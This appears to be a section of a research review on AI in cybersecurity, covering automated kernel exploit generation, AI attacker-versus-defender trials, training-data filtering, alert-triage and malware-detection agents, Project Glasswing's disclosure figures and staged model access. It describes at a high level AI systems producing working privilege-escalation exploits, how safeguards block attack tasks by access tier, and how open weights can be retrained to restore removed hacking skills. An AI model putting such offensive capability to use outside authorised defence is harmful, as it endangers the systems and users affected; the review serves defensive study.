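OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes the largest test so far, a defensive project in which the company used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel for flaws, exploit them and write patches. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), agents picked out important parts of the code and reported 2,308 possible flaws. Other agents confirmed 1,724 of these (about 75%) by triggering them in isolated test machines. The agents then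 wrote 948 working exploits that would let an ordinary user take complete control of a computer. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per exploit.

The agents searched for the flaws themselves, but people were already discussing a third of them publicly, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (2026). Whether the exploits worked depended heavily on how the computer was set up. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) reports that only 21 of the 948, about 2%, worked in a hardened environment that Google uses for a hacking contest, where programs can reach much less of the kernel. Restricting what programs can reach therefore protected against nearly all of these flaws before anyone had patched them. Still, 21 is close to the 26 such exploits that participants in Google's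 contest had demonstrated in all of 2026.

Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents wrote patches for all 948 flaws and that people reviewed the findings before reporting them. It adds that the model also found 81 serious flaws in Firefox. By writing exploits, OpenAI learned which of the 1,724 flaws were most urgent to fix, but an attacker with the same system could stop before patching.

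### A contest with AI on both sides

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches on the training platform Hack The Box to test whether AI attackers or defenders would win against each other, since separate scores for attack and repair don't show this. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable computers. Each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's, and all the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

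The defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while the attackers broke in 28.3% of the time, a statistically significant difference. But some defenders disrupted the services they were supposed to protect. The defenders patched a flaw and kept everything running in only 23.9% of cases, and in only 15.2% did they also keep the opponent out. Neither rate differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%. Balassone and colleagues took these results as evidence against claims that AI favors attackers.

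The study is too small to support a strong conclusion. With 46 teams, the difference between 28.3% and 15.2% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to +30 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a large advantage for attackers. The researchers also chose a statistical test that makes differences harder to detect, and described this as conservative. That description would be right if they were claiming to have found a difference, but their main claim is that there isn't one.

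The defenders' score depends even more on how success is defined. Attackers broke into 28.3% of the machines, so defenders score 71.7% if every machine that stayed safe counts as a success. Balassone and colleagues counted a safe machine only if the defender had also patched something and kept the services running, which lowers the score to 15%. Their stricter definition is reasonable, since many machines were safe only because the attacker was incompetent.

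The setup helped defenders by giving them full control of a single machine, while attackers started with only its network address. It also helped attackers, because defenders had to secure an unfamiliar computer while already under attack, and a match lasted only 15 minutes. Real defenders have longer to prepare but far more machines to protect. Claude Sonnet 4 is also much weaker than the models that now write exploits, and a stronger model on both sides could change the result in either direction.

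### Removing attack material from training

A developer whose model can both attack and defend might try to teach it only defense. The Chinese company Moonshot tried something like this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still above its predecessor's 33%.

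The filtering therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. This fits the case of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not train to hack. A model that can analyze how a program works can often find how it fails. Filtering might reduce skills that depend on obscure facts, such as the quirks of a particular industrial controller, more than skills that a model can derive from the code.

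One would also need scores for finding and patching flaws before and after the filtering to tell whether the remaining ability is mostly defensive. If those scores fell by the same amount, Moonshot would have made a model that is slightly weaker overall. Since the company published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) in November, anyone with enough computing power can train it on the missing material. At best, filtering like this makes misuse harder for people who lack the skill or money to retrain a model.

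### Planted flaws and known flaws

Planted flaws make it possible to measure a tool's recall. Nobody knows how many flaws the Linux kernel contains, so 1,724 could be most of them or a small fraction. In DARPA's final, the organizers knew of 63 flaws, so they could tell that the systems missed 9. But this measures recall only for the kinds of flaws that the organizers thought of and managed to insert. Some were deliberately easy to find because they were meant to test patching. The organizers also supplied the small programs that feed test inputs to each part of the software, which a team working on a new project would often have to write first.

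Known flaws occurred in real software, and they usually come with a human fix that researchers can use to judge an AI-written one. They also make a realistic test of attack, since real attackers learn from published patches. But the published fix is a problem for tests of repair, because it may have been in the model's training data or the model may look it up. 1Password excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have searched for the official patch.

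Using recent flaws reduces this risk, but the choice of flaws still affects the score. Of the 20 repair tasks in *cve bench*, 16 come from flaws disclosed after March 2026, but the selection leans toward small, self-contained fixes. 1Password chose fixes that spread across a program. That choice probably explains much of the gap between its 26% and the 71% that Team Atlanta's best agents achieved, so neither number is a good estimate of how often AI would correctly patch a new flaw in a hospital's software.

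Attack scores vary just as much. Mythos Preview solved most of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level exercises but took full control in only 6% of trials on Anthropic's harder tasks. It is fairly safe to compare models on the same test, but the difference between an exploit score on one set of flaws and a repair score on another is very weak evidence of the balance between attackers and defenders.

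## Trials of AI that detects intrusions and malware

A company with an unpatched flaw can still limit the damage from an attack if it notices the intruder in time. Four of the capabilities that Hendrycks and colleagues requested would help: detecting intruders and impersonators, recognizing disguised malicious code, noticing abnormal program behavior, and predicting an attack's next phase.

Large organizations usually give this work to a security operations center, a team of analysts who watch for signs of attack. Their software checks activity against a long list of rules and raises an alert when something matches. An analyst then either escalates the alert for deeper investigation or closes it, after which it may never be reviewed again.

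### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's computers produce a million events a day, such as logins and downloads, and 20 of them belong to an attack. A detector has a recall of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so it raises an alarm for one harmless event in a thousand. It catches about 20 malicious events, but it also raises about 1,000 false alarms, because nearly all the events are harmless. Its precision is therefore only about 2%.

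Perfect recall would add just one true alarm every five days. Reducing the false-alarm rate helps far more:

| False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 0.002% | 20 | 20 | 50% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010), which the 2021 agenda cites, gave further reasons for pessimism. It argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things that resemble its training examples than at spotting new kinds of attack. Mistakes are also more serious than in book recommendation, where customers just ignore a bad suggestion. Normal network activity varies so much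 that most unusual events are harmless, and an alert that something is unusual leaves the analyst to work out what it means. Language models may help to explain alerts by looking up related activity and describing it in words, but the same base rates apply to them as to any other detector.

Real base rates can be even lower than in the example. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) analyzed 115 million network alerts from a US supercomputing center with a security team of nine. The center's software raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and only about 0.01% of them were related to a successful attack. Nearly half were "benign triggers", in which a rule works correctly but the activity has a legitimate reason. For example, a rule might flag an outdated version of Java that the organization keeps to run an old program. A detector can't safely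 dismiss that alert without information about the old program. The center's network monitoring could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) had volunteers at a US university judge simulated alerts about suspicious logins. Half of one group's alerts were false, compared with 86% of the other's. Both groups typically caught about 85% of the real attacks, but the group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and its median precision was 33% instead of 80%. Most of the drop in precision occurred because that group saw fewer real attacks. Even if both groups had misjudged harmless alerts equally often, precision would have fallen to about 40%. The slowdown is better evidence that false alarms hurt analysts' work.

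### AI that sorts alerts

Intrusion detection is the request with the best evidence, since academic researchers have tested tools for it, some of them on real networks. Most of the recent studies are about triage, the sorting of alerts that an ordinary detector has already raised. Roelofs et al. (2024) tested a triage model at a company with over 50,000 employees. The model combined many weak signals and found all 592 attacks in the data, with only 2 false alarms. Field tests like this leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so the true share of attacks it caught may be lower.

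Trials in working security operations centers are rare. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small number had evidence from such centers.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can triage alerts by themselves. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity that included an attack, then gave 1,247 of the resulting alerts, one at a time, to agents using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The agents could search the surrounding records before deciding. The researchers tried five common ways of organizing an agent's work, and each missed at least 40% of the alerts that came from the attack.

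The agents often treated a search that returned nothing as proof that an alert was harmless. One design dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30% when they returned something. Asking an agent to review its own decisions increased the number of mistakes. In one design the review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79, and in another it corrected 25 and introduced 132.

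Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent investigates, another challenges its conclusion and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it, and it missed only 3.1% of attack alerts. But the researchers designed it after studying mistakes on the same alerts, and all but 5 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about failed requests to a web server. In this sample, those rules never fired on harmless activity, so escalating every alert from them would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than the new system did. A security team couldn't have known this in advance, but it makes the test a weak guide to how the system would perform on other attacks.

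The base rate of attacks was also unrealistically high, at 18% of alerts. The new system wrongly escalated about 1.2% of harmless alerts. With 50,000 alerts a day and the supercomputing center's base rate, that would mean about 600 false escalations for every 5 correct ones. Analysts would have far fewer alerts to read, but almost all of them would still be false alarms.

However, a tool can miss some alerts and still detect the attack that caused them. In one break-in that Yang and colleagues describe, an intruder took over a database server and used it to probe other computers, which set off over a thousand alerts. A tool that missed 40% of those could still have detected the attack.

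### Investigating after the alert

Once an analyst escalates an alert, someone has to find out what the intruder did. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on this task, using 25 incidents from websites that train junior analysts. The researchers work at Concordia University and Canada's defense research agency, and sell none of these models. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, answered 82% of the questions correctly on average but answered every question correctly in only 8 incidents. Each incident had about nine questions, and an early mistake could lead to wrong answers later. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious file from the network traffic couldn't answer questions about the file.

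Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scored 71%. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than any in the study, so the result is more useful as a record of progress than as a measure of the limits of current AI.

An agent can also reach the correct verdict after a poor investigation. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tests for "alert parroting", in which an agent restates the alert without finding anything new. It has 794 test cases based on 129 real incident patterns, and its grading starts from the assumption that no attack took place unless the agent supplies evidence beyond the alert. This is a fairly good test of the "quality of explanation" that Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure, because a well-written summary earns no credit by itself.

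### Experiments with assistants for analysts

Most of the large experiments on analysts who work with AI come from Microsoft, which sells the products it tested. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024), participants investigated two staged attacks, and a random half of the participants had Security Copilot, a language-model assistant. Among 147 professionals, those with the assistant were 7% more accurate and, at equal accuracy, 23% faster. Among 149 novices, the assistant raised accuracy by 35% and speed by 26%.

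The professionals had none of their usual tools, which may have made the assistant look more useful than it would be at work. They were 26% slower with it on questions about how to respond to the attack, probably because it often took over 20 seconds to load. Novices thought the assistant had saved them 38 minutes, but they finished only 5 minutes sooner than the control group, partly because many people in the control group gave up. User ratings are therefore weak evidence, including the 89% positive feedback that Microsoft reported for a related product in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024).

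Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, studied live operations instead, comparing 89 organizations that adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that didn't. From the third month, adopters took about 30% less time to resolve an incident, relative to the comparison group. The first two months showed no significant difference, and the later result was barely significant (p = 0.049). Bono and colleagues acknowledge that adopters might have hired more staff at the same time. They also measured only speed, so an analyst who closed cases too early would have counted as more productive.

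A later trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), is more informative because it measured mistakes. It is also the closest of these studies to the request for detecting impersonators, since phishing emails often imitate a trusted sender. In the trial, 167 professional analysts judged emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI. Another saw the AI agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. A third group got the emails in the same order but didn't know that AI was involved.

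Bono calculated that analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if they read only those that the agent flagged. That figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails in the sample. With 80% precision and recall, which Bono describes as close to Microsoft's internal measurements, the figure falls to 5. About four fifths of the gain comes from skipping emails, and the rest from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

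To study over-reliance, Bono gave some emails false verdicts. When the agent wrongly called a malicious email safe, analysts who saw the verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. When the agent wrongly called a safe email malicious, seeing the verdict didn't make analysts significantly more likely to agree. Bono concluded that people might as well not review the emails that the agent considers safe, since they mostly agree with it.

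By the trial's figures, a team whose analysts read only the emails the agent flags would catch 70% of malicious emails, because the agent catches 80% and analysts confirm 88% of those. If analysts also read the remaining emails, they find 54% of the ones the agent missed, which brings the total to about 81%. The control group caught roughly the same share without AI, and reading everything took about as long with the agent as without it. So the agent mostly lets a team save a lot of time by accepting somewhat lower recall, which can be worthwhile if the team would otherwise leave reports unread.

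University researchers have studied AI assistants inside operations centers, though with less emphasis on accuracy. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues worked in one center for over a year, developing an assistant with its analysts. Analysts who did more to shape the assistant trusted it more, and productivity improved. But Bono's trial shows that trust can be misplaced, so it would also be useful to know how often those analysts caught the assistant's errors. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues of a tool that explained its AI's output. Analysts rarely used the tool, and it didn't make them more accurate.

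### Recognizing malicious files

The evidence for AI that can recognize new malicious files by itself comes mainly from a vendor. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025) describes an agent that works out what a program does without its source code, much as a human reverse engineer would. It maps the program's structure, examines important functions with standard tools and records its findings in a "chain of evidence". A separate tool checks the claims in the agent's report against that record. In one case it flagged an unsupported claim that a piece of code was there to hinder analysis.

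The 2021 agenda suggested training models directly on huge numbers of binaries. Project Ire instead uses a general language model to operate existing tools. It also provides an explanation that analysts can check, which matters because no automatic test can confirm that a file is malicious the way a crash confirms a software flaw.

Microsoft reported two tests:

| Files | Precision | Recall | Harmless files flagged |
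|---|---|---|---|
| Public collection of Windows drivers | 98% | 83% | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files that other automated tools couldn't classify | 89% | 26% | 4% |

The second test is much more realistic, since its files were waiting for human experts and the agent had no clues about their origin. The agent missed about three quarters of the malware. Its precision also depended on the share of files that were malicious, which the reported rates imply was over half. If only 1% had been malicious, the same recall and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of about 6%. The agent could therefore save experts time on files that are already suspicious, but it would be poorly suited to scanning every file on a computer.

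### Abnormal programs and the next step of an attack

Researchers have done a lot of work on detecting abnormal program behavior but have rarely tested it in the field. One approach records which programs start others, which files they open and which addresses they contact. A word processor that opens a document, starts a command window and contacts an unknown server would look suspicious. Ndichu and colleagues found that representative studies of tools that reconstruct attacks, including those based on such records, overwhelmingly used public test data or simulations. It is hard to tell from such tests how many alarms a tool would raise on a real network, where a routine software update can also make a program behave in new ways.

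Predicting the next phase of an attack has received the least attention of the four requests. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls research on sequences of attackers' techniques "small but growing". Much of it uses ATT&CK, a public catalog of such techniques. Kuwano and colleagues, for example, predicted the next techniques of a group of attackers from those of similar groups, much as a film service predicts what a customer will like from the tastes of similar customers. *KillChainGraph* (Singh, Dhanraj and Huang, 2025) used the catalog to train models for seven phases of an attack, from scouting the target to achieving the attacker's goal. A catalog of attacks contains no ordinary activity, so it can't show how often such a model would raise a false alarm.

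*Deep Recurrent Hidden Markov Learning Framework for Multi-Stage Advanced Persistent Threat Prediction* (2026) reports how accurately a new model predicted attacks up to two steps ahead. After observing two steps, the model was right over 80% of the time, compared with 63% for an older statistical model. After four or more, both were nearly always right, but by then the attack was well under way. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested measuring lead time, but the paper counts steps. In the database break-in at the supercomputing center, the intruder began downloading files two minutes after connecting, so even a correct prediction would have helped only if the response was automatic.

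## Defensive flaw-hunting in real software

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for Mythos Preview, began in April 2026. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) lists the launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation (which Zemlin heads), Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software. The project later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

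Glasswing's partners search their own software, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report of May 22, reports that they had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after one month. Anthropic separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Claude Mythos Preview, which flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

Press accounts often confuse the partners' count of flaws with the open-source count. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* described the partners' 10,000 flaws as being in the open-source projects, then compared them with the 97 patches from the open-source count.

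The partners' count has since grown much faster. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, based on a survey of only some partners. Nobody has published how many of these the partners fixed. The open-source figures are smaller but much more informative, because Anthropic publishes a count for nearly every step.

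### From a candidate to an installed patch

A finding in an open-source project has to pass through several hands before it protects anyone:

1. Search. The model reports a candidate, which may be a crash or only a suspicion.
2. Triage. One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem and judges how serious it is.
3. Disclosure. The project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, get a private report. Some maintainers ask Anthropic to skip triage and send them everything.
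4. Patch and release. The maintainers write a fix, test it and publish a new version. Details normally stay private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner.
5. Installation. Everyone who uses the software has to update it.

Mythos Preview found, for example, a way to forge security certificates in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The wolfSSL developers have fixed the flaw, but each manufacturer still has to update its devices.

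Anthropic (2026) tracks the open-source findings on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded its totals for disclosures and patches in May, which makes a comparison possible:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
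| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

Of the 5,087 reports in November, 3,225 went to maintainers without outside review, so the rows are not a simple funnel. The biggest backlog was at triage, where roughly 28,000 candidates were waiting in November. Outside firms had confirmed about 4,100 findings that Anthropic had not yet sent out as reviewed reports, partly because it lacked the capacity and partly because some were already known. Maintainers had almost 4,500 reports that they had not yet resolved with a patch.

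Patching has improved, but slowly. The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, even though Anthropic more than tripled the number of reports. In May Anthropic said maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, but they had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, so the average presumably leaves out the slow cases. Anthropic also noted that many reports were recent and that it probably missed some patches released without public notice.

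Companies that scan their own code have fewer steps to complete. Anthropic's business customers used another of its models, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They did not have to wait for an outside firm and could assign paid staff.

VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, published a lower count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The researcher Patrick Garrity found only 217 fixed flaws in November, 15 more than in September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) traced the difference between 217 and 629 to two definitions. The 217 are entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, whereas the 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of repair, though it is still less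 than 2% of the candidates.

### Real bugs and real vulnerabilities

Anthropic's 94.2% precision covers only the one-sixth of candidates that outside firms had checked. Anthropic gives priority to serious findings, so the precision may differ for the rest. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the rate also counts as real any bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainers don't intend to fix.

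The severity ratings were less reliable. By May, people had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and 62.4% of them turned out to be that serious. Maintainers with limited time need to know which reports to read first, so inflated ratings waste almost as much of their time as false reports.

The case of curl, a data-transfer program with many billions of installations, shows that real flaws can pose little danger. In November its lead developer described receiving 45 reported vulnerabilities from Anthropic in one email (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The scanner had rated one medium and the other 44 low. When VulnCheck counted the published verdicts on 34 of them, curl had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. The share of actual vulnerabilities among the 34 was therefore between 18% and 44%.

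VulnCheck treated the rejections as a reason to doubt Anthropic's 94.2%, but Stenberg later concluded that 41 of the 45 reports (91%) had identified some kind of problem. Most of the rejected reports therefore described real bugs with no security consequences. No user had ever run into these problems, and Stenberg thought curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. Developers and researchers have examined curl unusually closely for years, so other projects probably have more serious flaws left to find.

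Garrity also took over 1,600 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but Anthropic uses that label when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug. It files flaws that others had already reported under "withdrawn", together with retractions and changed entries, so the ledger gives no clear rate of overlap. Such a rate would be useful evidence for the theory of offense and defense, where a lot depends on how often two searches find the same flaws.

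### Firefox, Google's agents and the DARPA finalists

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in the browser Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. This was over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Opus 4.6. Firefox is well placed to benefit, since Mozilla pays security engineers and the browser updates itself on most computers.

OpenAI's security model, GPT-6 Cyber, later found 81 serious flaws in Firefox, all previously unknown, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). Either the first search had missed many serious flaws, or programmers had added new ones since. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders gain most once they have found nearly every flaw, and Firefox's defenders had evidently not reached that point.

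A direct test would be to run two models on the same old version of Firefox. If each found 100 flaws and 50 were the same, that version would have about 200 flaws in total, assuming the searches were independent and all flaws were equally easy to find. The published figures of 271 and 81 don't include a count of shared flaws.

Google started earlier. Its agent Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite in 2024, before the faulty code reached an official release. In 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, which only attackers had known about. Google's analysts had seen signs of a coming attack, which helped them direct the search. The same year Google reported that CodeMender, an agent that writes patches, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in about six months, with people reviewing each one. That total is far smaller than Glasswing's figures, but it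 consists of completed repairs.

The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge also moved on to real software. DARPA offered them up to $10,000 per project for finding and fixing flaws, and watched how they worked with the maintainers. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, and had earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is $10,000 per flaw, which is expensive compared with a scan, but the prize money also covers fixing the flaws, which Glasswing struggles to get done.

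The teams first had to change their systems, because maintainers need readable reports and the contest had only required data for a scoring program. Trail of Bits built a new system to analyze the software inside medical devices, which often comes only as binaries, and its researchers found that AI still has difficulty with binaries. The 2021 agenda had specifically asked for models of binaries.

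Operators of power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure have been slow to accept the teams' help. Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators considered their human security staff sufficient, some didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, and others wanted to take part but couldn't get permission.

### The work that falls on maintainers

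Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and AI first added to their work through false vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, showed one about a function that didn't exist, with an invented crash. Curl stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in February 2026 because it was receiving so many reports like this.

The reports then improved, but handling them took more work. Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (October 2026) describes AI-aided reports as typically accurate, though far too wordy, and says curl could not ignore them without leaving its users exposed. Maintainers can sometimes dismiss a false report in minutes, but they need hours or days to assess a correct one. Curl received about ten new reports a day for part of that month, according to Stenberg's weekly letter of October 24, 2026. At two hours each, these would take 20 hours of work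 a day.

Curl responded by handling less serious flaws in public. Since October 26, only reports of high or critical severity stay private, as Stenberg (2026) explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Anyone can now help assess the others, and over 90% of recent submissions would have qualified for public handling. The drawback is that attackers can read about minor flaws before curl has fixed them. The project also limited each contributor to two proposed code changes at a time, after a rise in AI-written changes that their senders didn't always seem to understand.

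Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced part of its response, OSS Scanner, which sends findings without human review to projects that sign up. This relieves Anthropic's bottleneck by moving the checking to maintainers, so Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only for projects that can already keep up with serious reports.

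Money can help if it pays for people. Besides its $4 million in donations, Anthropic has set up a fund with $35 million in credits for its models, as described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Credits can pay for AI that sorts reports or drafts patches, but they can't pay maintainers for their time.

Another response is to attach a patch to each report. Zemlin wrote that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, had come to find some AI-written patches "pretty good", and many of the 45 reports to curl included one. But Stenberg observed that his team can usually fix a flaw quickly once they have confirmed it, and that most of the time goes into understanding the report and deciding whether it matters. For curl, attached patches therefore help with the quicker part of the job. They may save more time in projects where repairs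 are difficult. Even there, someone has to review them, because AI-written patches that pass every test can still be wrong.

Careful checking before disclosure seems more promising. KIberblick runs a small AI-aided search that verifies each finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported in 15 projects. The company is describing its own service, however, and 15 projects is a small sample. Checking also slows discovery, a tradeoff Anthropic faces with its 28,000 candidates.

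### A shield until the patch arrives

In November 2026, OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, a tool for protecting Linux systems until a patch is installed. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026), an AI agent reproduces an exploit and writes a "shield", a small program that runs inside the Linux kernel and blocks the behavior the exploit depends on. The agent tests whether the shield stops the exploit and the service still works. Once a human operator approves the shield, it takes effect without a restart, and it is removed when the real patch arrives.

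A hospital that can't restart its servers until Sunday could start using such a shield on Tuesday. It would still have to install Shirudo and have someone approve the shield, so the organizations that are slowest to patch may also be slow to adopt it. Like a bad patch, a shield can block one route to a flaw and miss another. In a controlled experiment, a shield written by OpenAI's coding agent blocked an attack on a recent flaw called Java4Shell, but Shirudo is too new to have a field record.

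Shirudo checks a cryptographic signature on each shield before loading it, to keep attackers from using Shirudo to install malicious software. This protection depends on whoever holds the signing keys.

### Giving strong models to defenders first

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to fix important software before then. OpenAI has likewise offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers at first.

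Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing with its program for vetted security professionals in October. The merged program now has three levels of access. The Hacker News describes a test of Opus 5.5 on 50 attack tasks, in which the safeguards stopped all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users with defensive access, and none for users allowed to test systems by breaking into them. For that last group, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards. At that level, protection against misuse depends on how well Anthropic vets its customers.

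Some critics say the restriction exaggerates the danger and advertises the product. In a May blog post, reposted as *Mythos Finds a Curl Vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg called the limited release a successful marketing stunt. Mythos had reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but his team found that only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. Researchers at the DARPA finalists told Cybersecurity Dive that their open-source systems already did similar work at much lower cost, although they have competing tools to promote.

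Others worry that some defenders will not get access to these tools. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) relates the question of access to an old dispute among security researchers. The duty to avoid harm favors withholding a tool that helps attackers much more than defenders, while the hacker tradition of full disclosure favors publishing it so that every defender can use it and companies feel pressure to fix their products. Zemlin, who supports Glasswing, also argued that strong security tools must not be limited to organizations with large budgets.

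The case for giving defenders access first depends on how long their head start lasts and how much they repair in that time. The head start was fairly short, since by September the openly available GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's harder exploitation tasks. Mozilla used the time well, but most of the open-source findings still had no patch in November. Giving large firms early access therefore looks more useful than finding flaws early in volunteer projects, unless someone also pays for the repairs.

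### Checking the toolmakers' figures

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found the data suspicious, because maintainers had patched so few of the flaws and Anthropic was asking outsiders to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. A reader replied that Schneier couldn't know this without the missing data either.

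Anthropic had explained in May that it was keeping details secret because describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It had also opened the ledger to partly make up for this secrecy. For each finding it plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a kind of fingerprint computed from the full description. Changing a single character would change the hash, so when Anthropic later releases the description, anyone can check that it matches. By November the dashboard listed about 95 public CVE records, entries in the standard catalog of known flaws, with the project and type of flaw for each.

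The hashes prevent Anthropic from rewriting a finding afterward. They don't show that the flaw was serious, and they cover only 7,349 entries, about a fifth of the candidates. The partners' 129,000 flaws have no ledger. Anthropic had not responded to a question about VulnCheck's criticism by the time *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) was published.

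Patches and CVE records are stronger evidence than candidate counts, because other people have to accept that a problem exists. VulnCheck found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026 up to early November. Attackers had exploited two of these flaws. Garrity took this as a sign that the findings are of little use to attackers, but the number would also be low if maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know which flaws attackers would have found without Glasswing, and we can't learn that from a toolmaker's own records.

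## Incident reports of attacks carried out with AI

Most public information about attackers' use of AI comes from companies that caught them. AI developers can read what their customers ask a model to do, but they see only part of what happens to the victims. Security firms see the traces intruders leave on victims' computers, and sometimes the intruders' own servers, but they often have to guess which model the intruders used.

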